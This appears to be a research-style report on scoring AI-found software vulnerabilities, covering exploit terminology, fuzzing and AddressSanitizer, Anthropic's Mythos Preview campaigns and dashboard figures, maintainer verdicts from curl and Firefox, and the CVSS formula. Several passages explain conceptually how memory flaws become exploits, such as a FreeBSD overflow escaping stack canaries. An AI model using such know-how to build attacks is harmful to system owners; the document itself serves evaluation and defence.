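# Scoring AI vulnerability discovery by severity, novelty, cost and counterfactual impact

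## What is being measured when an AI finds a software flaw

Vulnerability discovery is the search for mistakes in software that would let someone read data they should not see, take over the machine, or knock it offline. People have done this work for decades, by hand and with automated tools. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do it too. A tester gives the model a program's source code, a way to run the program and an instruction to look for flaws. The companies that build these models publish the results as evidence of how capable and how dangerous the models have become. Scoring these results means deciding how much each flaw should count as evidence, which a count of flaws alone does not settle.

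### From a crash to an exploit

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. Most bugs have nothing to do with security. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* notes that the effect can be as slight as demonstrating that the flaw exists, and that people usually call such an exploit a proof of concept. A claim that a model "wrote an exploit" can therefore mean that it wrote a file that crashes a program or a tool that takes over a server.

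"Zero-day" is an even looser term. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings for "zero-day vulnerability" alone, depending on whether the vendor knows of the flaw, whether the public does, and whether a fix exists. In the AI literature, "zero-day" usually means a bug that nobody previously knew existed, as it does in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). An N-day, by contrast, is a publicly known flaw with a patch that many machines have yet to install.

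An invented example shows how these terms relate. Suppose a photo-sharing site uses a small library to read image files, which can include a caption preceded by its length. The library sets aside 64 bytes for the caption, then copies in the number of bytes given by that length without checking that they fit. A model reading the code notices the missing check and reports it. The report is a candidate because nobody has confirmed it yet. The model then builds an image with a 500-byte caption and opens it, and the program crashes. This image is a proof of concept. A memory-error detector, run on the same image, records a write past the end of the 64 bytes, and this check makes the candidate a validated finding. The flaw becomes an accepted vulnerability when the library's maintainer reads the report, sees that any stranger can upload an image to the site, and agrees that this is a security problem.

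So far the photograph only crashes the server. To do more, an attacker has to choose the 436 surplus bytes so that they overwrite something useful, typically the address of the code that the program will run next. Modern systems have defences against this. The compiler can place a secret value, called a stack canary, next to that address and have the program halt if the value changes. The operating system can load code at random locations, so the attacker doesn't know what address to write. Unless the attacker gets round these defences, the flaw is only a way to crash the server. A photograph that gets round them is a working exploit, because uploading it gives the attacker control of the machine.

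Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, includes a real case of each ending. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash any machine that responds over TCP, the internet's basic connection protocol. In FreeBSD, it found a 17-year-old overflow much like the invented one. The system copied up to 400 bytes from a network request into a space with room for 96. A canary would normally have blocked the attack, but the compiler setting that FreeBSD used added canaries only to functions containing arrays of characters, and this array held integers. FreeBSD's core also loaded at a fixed address. The model's exploit gave an outsider complete control of the server. Carlini and colleagues admit that, from the source code alone, they might have judged the flaw unexploitable.

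### Fuzzers, static analysers, memory-error detectors and CVE identifiers

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, an approach that the fuzzer AFL popularised (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*). The fuzzer starts from a few valid files, changes some bytes, runs the program and records which parts of the code executed. If a changed file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. Starting from an image with a caption, it would probably produce an oversized caption length quickly. It does worse when a flaw needs a rare combination of conditions. Mythos Preview found a bug in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library, that appears only when a single frame contains 65,536 slices, where real video uses a handful. A fuzzer that watches for crashes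 also misses flaws that don't cause them, such as a login page that admits the wrong person.

A static analyser searches source code without running it, so it can check code that no test input reaches. Simple analysers match patterns, such as any call to a copying function that has often caused flaws. More elaborate ones trace data from a source that outsiders control, like an uploaded file, to a sensitive operation, like a memory copy, and raise an alarm if they find no check in between. Because an analyser cannot work out every value the program will hold when it runs, it also flags copies that are safe, and somebody has to sort through the alarms.

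Memory-error detectors make errors visible, but a person, a fuzzer or a model must first supply an input that triggers them. Detectors are needed because a C or C++ program can write a few bytes outside its proper memory and keep running with no sign of a problem. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) described the detector that is now the usual choice in *AddressSanitizer*. When the compiler builds the program, it inserts a check before each memory access. The checks consult a map called shadow memory, which uses one byte to record how many of each eight bytes of the program's memory are safe to access. The tool places an off-limits area, or redzone, on either side of each object. It also keeps freed memory off-limits in quarantine for a while to catch late attempts to use it. Any off-limits access stops the program and produces a report of exactly where it happened. Programs ran 73%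 slower on average in the original tests; LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation now gives a typical slowdown of two times.

AddressSanitizer misses some memory errors, such as an access that jumps over the redzone around one object and lands inside another valid object. But Serebryany and colleagues report no false positives after they fixed some early conflicts with compiler features. Much AI bug-hunting concentrates on memory errors because this automatic check easily separates real ones from those a model invents. An AddressSanitizer report does not show that an attacker can reach the faulty code or gain anything by it. Carlini and colleagues concede that they lose this near-perfect check for logic bugs, where code breaks its security rules without misusing memory.

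Once a flaw becomes public, it usually gets a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-4747 for the FreeBSD overflow. The identifier gives everyone a common name for the flaw but doesn't indicate its severity. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, many of them makers of the affected software, assign the identifiers. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), flaws should be counted separately if they can be fixed independently. If a buffer overflow happens only when an integer overflow happens, the pair should count as one vulnerability. Ten products that share the same faulty code share one identifier, while ten products whose programmers each made the same mistake separately should get ten. An organisation unsure whether two issues are separable should assign a single identifier. If it cannot decide whether something is a vulnerability at all, it should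 still assign one. The number of CVEs therefore depends a good deal on the judgement of the organisations assigning them.

### Why developers moved to unknown flaws

The older way to test a model was with a benchmark of known flaws. The tester takes a published vulnerability, restores the version of the software that had it, and asks the model to find or exploit it. Every model gets the same tasks, and the tester knows the answers.

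Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for moving on from their benchmarks. The first is saturation. Mythos Preview could solve most of the problems in the benchmarks, so they could no longer measure further improvement. The second is memorisation. Published flaws come with advisories, patches and sometimes full walkthroughs, which can end up in a model's training data. When the team asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. They argue that finding a previously unknown flaw must be a genuine discovery, because the flaw cannot have been in the training data.

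When models saturate one test, people can build a harder one. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) assembled 132 published flaws in applications' own rules about who may do what, and disguised the software so that models would not recognise it. The best of six agents succeeded in 23.11% of attempts, each limited to 20 minutes and $5. This result is little evidence of what the strongest models can do. The researchers also tried GPT-6 Astra on ten of the unsolved flaws, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt.

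The memorisation argument also has a limit, because a new flaw can closely resemble an old one. An unchecked length field is among the most familiar mistakes in C programming, and a model that has read hundreds of advisories about it may recognise the next instance with little reasoning. Carlini and colleagues themselves credit the success of language models partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs".

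Yang and colleagues compared how well the six agents attacked 20 of their flaws when the software was disguised and when its product names and version numbers were restored. Each condition included 240 attempts, covering every agent and flaw with and without access to the source code. Agents succeeded in 51 attempts (21.25%) with the software disguised and 98 (40.83%) with the names restored, although the researchers withheld the advisory and the exploit in both conditions. On Copyparty, a file server, restoring the names raised success from 2 attempts in 12 to all 12. Agents drew explicitly on knowledge of past vulnerabilities in 24.2% of the attempts with names restored. On Gitea, a code-hosting application, such knowledge misled one agent, which pursued unrelated old flaws and missed the one being tested. All 20 flaws were already public, so the experiment cannot show how often a model's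 new find is an old bug in a new place.

A flaw's resemblance to known flaws weakens the claim that the model that found it reasons about unfamiliar code from first principles. It does much less to weaken the claim that the model is dangerous because, as Carlini and colleagues observe, most human bug-hunters also reuse known classes of flaw.

Moving to unknown flaws also removes the answer key, which causes most of the difficulties in scoring. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in a given piece of software, so a tester cannot calculate what share the model found, and two developers who searched different software have no common scale for comparing their results.

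### Why a count is not a score

A campaign is one organised search, including all the runs that found nothing. Suppose one campaign searches a desktop font converter and finds 100 inputs that crash it. After a crash, the user loses a moment reopening the program. A second campaign searches a mail server and finds three flaws, each of which lets a stranger on the internet take over the server. The first campaign has the higher count, but any attacker would prefer one of the mail server flaws to all 100 crashes.

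Suppose the hundred crashes come from 12 faulty functions, so that 12 repairs remove them all, and a fuzzer left running over a weekend finds ten of the 12. Suppose also that the mail-server campaign cost forty times as much, and that a human researcher had reported one of its three flaws a week earlier. The count leaves out all of these facts, though they matter in judging what the campaigns achieved, and the last two weigh against the mail-server campaign.

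Counts for the whole industry have the same weakness. Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that public disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Over those eight months the group counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, against 127 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for the year by 13 November and estimated that about 1.4% had been exploited, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. That would be some 1,400 flaws, about ten times Google's figure, which suggests that the two organisations define "exploited" differently. A low share also doesn't prove that the other flaws are harmless, since owners may have patched many of them before attackers tried to use them.

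A useful score has to answer these questions:

- Is the flaw real, and who or what checked? A candidate, a validated finding and an accepted vulnerability are different achievements.
- How bad is it? A person or a formula such as CVSS, the standard severity scale, can rate the harm, or someone can try to build an exploit and see how far it gets.
- Would it have come to light anyway? Novelty means only that the flaw was not publicly known or already reported. Counterfactual impact is the difference the AI's find made, compared with what a named baseline (a fuzzer, a static analyser, an earlier model, a human researcher) would have found by a given time and at a given cost.
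- What did it cost, counting the failed runs and the hours people spent checking candidates?
- How does a skilled person do, given the same target and the same time?

### What an attacker could do, and what a defender gains

How much each answer matters depends on who is asking. An AI developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, perhaps against a capability threshold in its own safety framework, needs to estimate what an attacker could do with it. A software company deciding whether to run the model on its own code needs to estimate how much it would help defenders.

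For an attacker, one reliable way in is worth more than any number of crashes, and market prices reflect this. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days. Pesoli and colleagues stress that such sums buy exclusive, working capability and are not the price of a bug. Attackers also have cheaper options. In the Verizon breach figures that Pesoli and colleagues cite, attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases and by abusing credentials in 22%. Greig reports that Google's researchers attribute the 2026 rise in exploitation to fast weaponisation of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". A score for attackers' purposes that counted only unknown flaws would therefore leave out the skill of turning a published patch into an attack, which may matter more at present.

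Defenders gain when a fix reaches the machines that need it. Finding three severe flaws in abandoned software doesn't help them until someone fixes it, while a hundred small crashes reported with tests and patches may be valuable. Attackers can discard their false candidates, but defenders' false candidates go to maintainers. Pesoli and colleagues expect maintainers' time for checking, patching and releasing to become the bottleneck as candidates get cheaper to produce. The baseline also differs, because finding a flaw that a free fuzzer would have caught adds little to what attackers can already do but still helps maintainers who never ran the fuzzer.

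The two scores can differ widely on the same findings, as Mythos Preview's work on the Linux kernel shows. The model found a number of flaws that allow writes outside the proper memory, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them over the network because of the kernel's layered defences. These flaws would add almost nothing to an attacker-side score for that model. A defender would still want all of them fixed, because flaws that are of little use singly can be combined. The model did this in nearly a dozen exploits for attackers who already have an account on the machine, chaining two, three or sometimes four flaws together.

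## Records of real bug-finding campaigns

Companies that use AI models to search real software for flaws publish running totals of what they find. The most detailed is Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. Anthropic runs these searches alongside Project Glasswing, a programme it launched in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview. The dashboard of 2 November 2026 covers a year of findings, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still cited its totals on 30 November.

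### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's totals shrink by a factor of 60 between the first stage and the last.

| Stage | Total | Who decides | What the decision means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Claude | The model produced a distinct crash or a hypothesis about a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | One of six outside security firms | The firm examined the candidate and tried to reproduce it |
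| Confirmed | 6,009 | The same firm | The bug is real |
| Reported | 5,087 | The firm or Anthropic | The maintainer has received a report |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer | The maintainer has replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer | The project released a fix after the report |

The reports took two routes, so not every row is a subset of the one above. The outside firms checked and sent 1,862 of them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for raw findings. It warns that these may include false positives. About 4,100 confirmed bugs had not gone out through the firms. Maintainers will already have known about some of these, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many others because it lacks the capacity.

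The number of direct reports was higher a month earlier, at nearly 5,000 in early October (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic then found that many of them duplicated its other findings, and it stopped counting those and some that it had withdrawn.

Firms engaged by Anthropic reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, which Anthropic reports as a true positive rate of 94.2%. The reviewing firm reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is a real bug and rates its severity, but need not establish that the bug is new or that the maintainer will want to fix it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the rate includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings. The latter are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because outsiders can't normally reach the code or because the project never promised to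 withstand that sort of attack. Anthropic counts them because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainer has seen anything. It describes the rate as only a proxy for impact and regards the number of patches as more reliable, though slower to arrive. The 6,009 is therefore a count of findings validated by the firms, not of vulnerabilities accepted by maintainers.

The rate also covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high in severity, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample, and multiplying 37,966 by 94.2% would not reliably estimate how many are real. Based on the dashboard alone, the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed candidate is false, to 99%, if every one is real.

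The share of reviewed candidates that the firms confirmed rose from 91.4% on 26 August to 94.2% on 2 November, but new reviews cannot explain the whole rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by 26 August the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates and confirmed 4,576 of them. By 2 November the reviewed total had grown by 1,368 and the confirmed total by 1,433, which is more than new reviews could add even if every one ended in a confirmation. The number of reviewed but unconfirmed candidates fell from 432 to 367, so either the firms changed or completed some earlier verdicts, or Anthropic dropped some failed candidates from the count. Anthropic's notes on changes between updates explain falls in three other totals but not this one. Some of the improvement therefore comes from changes to earlier verdicts or to the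 count, not from the models getting more accurate.

None of the stages counts accepted vulnerabilities. A report counts as acknowledged even if the maintainer replies "this is not a security problem", and as patched even if the bug was harmless. The closest measure is the number of identifiers: 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices that projects publish on GitHub. One finding can have both, so if each has at most one of each kind, the identifiers cover between 503 and 733 distinct findings. That range is only a rough guide to the number of accepted vulnerabilities, because maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing an advisory, and organisations also assign CVEs in doubtful cases.

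### VulnCheck's critique

Patrick Garrity, a researcher who has followed Project Glasswing since its launch, gives the harshest reading of these figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far that year, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. One, in the publishing platform Ghost, lets a visitor read the site's database without logging in. He also found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 37,966 candidates, and called this "a staggering failure".

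The ledger is a list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether they were altered. This stops Anthropic from rewriting a finding to match a flaw that someone else announces later. The hash doesn't show that the finding is valid, and the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records. Before the disclosure period ends, outsiders see little beyond the hash, the dates, the status and the severity ratings. VulnCheck's statement that Anthropic has made 7,349 findings public is misleading because that figure counts all entries, most of which still hide the project and the flaw.

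Poireault divides the 7,349 entries into 4,866 reports still awaiting a fix, 217 fixed findings, 193 findings that Anthropic has yet to send, and 2,073 duplicates or withdrawn entries. He treats the first three groups, 5,276 entries in all, as real and unique vulnerabilities. They can't all be counted as such, because more than 3,000 of them went to maintainers without an outside check.

The ledger's 217 fixes and the dashboard's 629 come from the same program on the same day. The dashboard counts every reported finding for which the project has since released a fix, even if nobody there answered the report. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) identifies the 217 as the part of the 629 that also has the status "fixed" in the ledger. It is unclear why the other 412 lack that status. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already found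 a similar mismatch in September, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and suspected that nobody was checking the ledger properly.

Garrity's later claim that fixes have stalled depends heavily on the choice of source. Between the two snapshots, the ledger gained 15 fixes, while the dashboard gained 208. His own count of 442 CVEs also suggests that 217 is too low, since projects commonly publish a CVE together with the release that fixes the flaw. His count exceeds the dashboard's 230 CVEs too, probably because he also searched CVE records, advisories and Linux kernel changes for Anthropic's name, which turned up findings that never passed through the ledger.

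Using 629 instead of 217 improves the record, but 629 is still only 12% of the reports sent. The low share is partly due to delay. The ledger listed about 2,300 reported findings in early September and about 5,080 two months later, so many maintainers may have had their reports for only a few weeks. The timing is hard to determine because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. A patch also takes longer to write than a report does to send, especially in a project with one or two volunteers.

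Anthropic attributes the much larger gap between candidates and reports to a shortage of reviewers. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked" on the human capacity to validate findings, with about 6,000 of more than 29,000 reviewed at that point. This is a fair answer to anyone who divides fixes by candidates, since a maintainer cannot fix a bug that nobody has reported. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about maintainers' workload, because Anthropic's remedy was to offer projects unreviewed reports, which moves the checking from firms that it pays to people who may be unpaid. Delay can also make reports redundant, and Garrity found 18 published findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

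KIberblick, by contrast, reported 120 findings from its own AI-assisted search to 15 projects, and 80% of them were fixed. It checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before sending it to maintainers. The site has an interest in its own method, as VulnCheck does in selling vulnerability data, and maintainers can absorb 120 findings across 15 projects far more easily than 5,087 across 680. Still, the comparison suggests that AI-found bugs need not have a low patch rate.

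Many repairs don't appear on Anthropic's dashboard because Glasswing's partners search their own code and don't have to report the results there. According to Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Mozilla reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that it found and fixed an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs with that model and others. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The timing is consistent with partners fixing flaws in bulk, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws Claude found, because other companies' models and ordinary researchers were also at work that month. The partners' 10,000 flaws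 have no published breakdown like the dashboard's, so they may include candidates as well as confirmed bugs.

### Two exploited flaws out of 442

Garrity treats the low number of exploited flaws as evidence against Anthropic's warnings about danger. Two of the 442 CVEs were exploited, or 0.45%, about a third of the 1.4% that VulnCheck estimated for all the year's new CVEs. At the general rate, about six would have been exploited. The shortfall could be chance, since two or fewer would be exploited about 5% of the time if each of the 442 had a 1.4% chance of exploitation. The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to AI. Anthropic's CVEs mostly date from April onwards, so attackers had less time to use them. They also concern open-source projects, while the general figure includes the commercial products that companies expose to the internet.

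A deeper problem with the comparison is that the general rate includes flaws that defenders learned of only because attackers were already using them. A flaw that Anthropic finds first and reports privately cannot enter the count that way. Attackers can still exploit it later on machines whose owners haven't installed the patch, but without the advantage of surprise. If Project Glasswing worked perfectly, nobody would ever exploit any of its finds. We would therefore expect a low exploitation rate whether the flaws were trivial or were dangerous but fixed before attackers could use them.

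The rate is even less informative about an attacker with the same model. Such an attacker would keep the best finds secret and choose targets for their value, whereas Anthropic searches software it wants to protect and then warns the owners.

### How curl and Mozilla judged their reports

Maintainers' verdicts can show more directly which flaws are dangerous and which are trivial. The fullest public account comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Mythos Preview's first scan of curl, in May 2026, produced five findings labelled "confirmed". After hours of checking, the maintainers accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and one as an ordinary bug, and rejected the other three.

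In the autumn curl signed up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends reports without human review to projects that agree to receive them. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, explains that Anthropic had recently found a high-severity vulnerability in curl, so Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, thought another scan might be useful. On 5 November the scanner delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, rating one medium and 44 low.

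VulnCheck's critique used a tally from partway through the review, when curl's maintainers had published 34 of the reports. They had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the final count. The maintainers accepted five of the 45 reports, all as low severity, so they must have reversed at least one of the six earlier confirmations. They classed 36 as "just bugs" and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and the patch it recommended would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

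Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that "just a bug", curl's label for rejected reports, also covers flaws whose security risk is too slight to rate as low. Curl has been raising the bar for a low rating, and now rejects more reports of flaws that could cause harm only in far-fetched circumstances. Some of the 36 might have received a CVE a year earlier, even with the same code and the same report.

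On these figures, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, and five (11%) identified an accepted vulnerability. The first percentage is close to the outside firms' 94.2% because the firms count a real bug as valid even when the maintainer considers it too remote to matter, which was the reason for most of curl's rejections. The curl reports are mainly evidence that Anthropic's true positive rate measures something less useful than its name suggests, although VulnCheck cites them as grounds for doubting the rate itself. Because nobody had screened these 45 reports, they also hint that most of Anthropic's unreviewed candidates are real bugs, but one project is weak evidence about 30,000 candidates. Curl's 11% would be an equally poor guide to the firms' reviewed findings, which lean towards severe flaws.

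Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". In this batch, 80% were ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% among all the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026. Most of the 45 were about problems that no user had ever run into, but the maintainers still had to read reports that Stenberg found far too long, and usually had to write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later. By then, curl's key maintainers were already overloaded by an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). This led curl to start handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if future scans find only trivial flaws.

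Early in 2026, Anthropic approached Mozilla with more than a dozen Firefox security bugs and tests that reproduced them. Mozilla then invited the company to submit more bugs in bulk without validating each one first, according to SC Media. Anthropic said that in the whole effort it scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 unique reports (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). It used Claude Opus 4.6, a predecessor of Mythos Preview, and sent the reports over two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

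Thurrott's *Mozilla Partners with Anthropic to Better Secure Firefox* quotes Mozilla as saying that 22 of the bugs were security-sensitive and deserved CVEs, 14 of them with high severity. Mozilla called the rest "90 other bugs". That makes 112 in total, so Mozilla apparently regarded every report as a real bug and about a fifth of them as vulnerabilities.

| Reports | Total | Real bugs, per the maintainer | Accepted vulnerabilities |
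|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2026 | 112 | 112 (100%) | 22 (20%), 14 of high severity |
| curl, May 2026 | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%), low severity |
| curl, November 2026 | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%), all low severity |

The acceptance rates for the two large batches are fairly close, but Mozilla got 14 serious flaws and curl got none. A browser runs code from every website its user visits, so attackers can easily exploit an error in its memory handling. They can exploit many of curl's errors only when the settings are unusual or a programmer has been careless. Both maintainers were also judging incompletely filtered reports. A developer that submitted only its most convincing findings would have a higher acceptance rate but might leave more real vulnerabilities undisclosed.

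### What campaign records leave out

Campaign records are strong evidence that models find real flaws in large numbers. Outside firms reproduced about 6,000 bugs, and hundreds of projects have shipped fixes. Even by a strict standard, that is too many to attribute to a few lucky finds. Several of the published flaws are clearly serious. One made wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, accept forged security certificates for any site. Another gave outsiders administrator rights on the messaging platform Rocket.Chat.

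The same records contain little about failed searches. Anthropic's dashboard starts with candidates, so it omits searches that produced none. Readers cannot tell from the 37,966 candidates how many files the models examined, or how often they searched the same file before finding something. The Firefox figures imply about one report for every 54 files and one accepted vulnerability for every 270, but they don't show how many runs each file took. Without the number of attempts, outsiders cannot work out how likely a model is to find a flaw in code that an attacker cares about.

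The totals also lack a baseline, so outsiders cannot subtract what a fuzzer or a human auditor would have found in the same projects.

Ranking models by their records is just as hard. Before Mythos Preview's scan in May, curl's developers had used other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex, which helped to identify 200–300 issues and "a dozen or more" confirmed vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek. Mythos Preview then found one, but it was searching code from which the easier flaws had already been removed, so a direct comparison of the counts would unfairly rank it last. Stenberg concluded at the time that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. The high-severity flaw that Anthropic reported later suggests that the May scan was a poor measure of what its models could find.

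Differences in reporting rules also make campaigns hard to compare. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. That is about 17 reports per project, against about seven on Anthropic's dashboard. These figures aren't directly comparable, because all of the pilot's reports had been checked, most of Anthropic's 5,087 had not, and the two campaigns covered different software. Anthropic's totals also combine findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. A fair comparison of two models would require running both on the same version of the same code with the same budget, recording the searches that found nothing, and having one set of reviewers judge the results without knowing which model produced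 them.

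## Severity ratings given by people and by formula

Comparing two models' findings requires a common scale for how much harm each flaw allows. The usual one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. A US government advisory council commissioned it in 2003, and FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents, has maintained it since 2005.

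### How CVSS turns eight answers into a number

Under version 3.1, a rater answers eight questions about the flaw. Seven of the answers have fixed numerical values, and the eighth, on scope, determines which variant of the formula applies.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
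| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special conditions or preparation | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for low and high if scope changes) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether a victim must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the attack can affect resources outside the flawed component's authority | Unchanged or changed |
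| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much secrecy, correctness and service the owner loses, rated separately | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of published flaws, gives the formula in *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. When scope is unchanged, it works like this:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
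- Impact = 6.42 × combined loss
- Base score = exploitability + impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If scope changes, impact becomes 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵, and the sum of impact and exploitability goes up by 8% before the cap. Scores up to 3.9 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

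A flaw like the one in OpenBSD lets anyone on the internet crash a server without logging in. The attacker works over the network, at will, with no privileges and no help from a user, so exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The only loss is availability, and it is total, so the combined loss is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 and impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Before rounding, exploitability and impact add up to 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, a high score.

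If the same attacker can instead run any code on the server, exploitability stays at 3.89, but all three losses are total. The combined loss is 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915, which gives an impact of 5.87. Adding exploitability gives 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Anthropic's dashboard lists that score for the Rocket.Chat flaw that gave outsiders administrator rights.

The takeover scores only 1.3 times as high as the crash. The crash causes an outage, perhaps a long one if the attacker keeps coming back, whereas the takeover may cost the server's owner every customer record on it and let the intruder use the machine to attack others. The gap in market price is wider still, because exploit brokers pay millions for working access, which a flaw that can only crash a program doesn't provide.

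A CVSS total behaves much like a count of flaws, because the worst flaw scores only about three times as much as the most trivial ones. Three remote takeovers total 29.4 points, which is less than four remote crashes (30.0) or nine minor crashes in a desktop program at 3.3 points each (29.7).

### Where the numbers came from

The CVSS specification doesn't explain why network access scores 0.85, or why the formula contains a fifteenth power. In 2018 Jonathan Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC objected that the formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified" (as recounted in Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, 2023). Scorers choose from ordered categories, and the formula converts these to numbers and multiplies them, which assumes that the size of the differences between categories is known. Everyone agrees that an attack over the network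 is worse than one that needs physical access, but nobody has measured how much worse.

In a TechTarget interview, *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, Art Manion, one of Spring's co-authors, compared this to adding "fastest + fastest". He also objected to the fixed balance between the three kinds of loss, because a crash may be far worse than data theft for someone running safety-critical equipment. CVSS has optional environmental metrics that let an owner give availability more weight, but Manion finds that most people use only the published base score. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) also criticised the system for ignoring consequences for human life, for instance when the flaw is in a medical device.

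Spring then helped to test the formula in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022). The paper begins by describing how FIRST's CVSS group developed the formula. Members sorted a sample of real flaws into five levels of severity. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each flaw in the score range for its level, and the mathematicians almost succeeded. The equation's constants come from fitting a curve to expert opinion, so they may have no other justification.

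To check the official scores, 12 members of the CVSS group compared pairs of answer combinations and recorded which combination in each pair was worse. They covered the 66 combinations that account for 90% of the flaws in the NVD. The researchers then merged the 12 rankings by a voting procedure. The official scores differed from the nearest scores consistent with the merged ranking by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 combinations fell in the wrong severity level.

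This is good evidence that the formula reproduces the opinion of the people who maintain it, but it is no evidence that their opinion tracks real harm. Mell and colleagues accept most of the mathematical criticism and defend the scores only as a way to rank flaws by severity. If the scores are good only for ranking, there is no basis for adding them up or for calling one flaw 1.3 times as severe as another.

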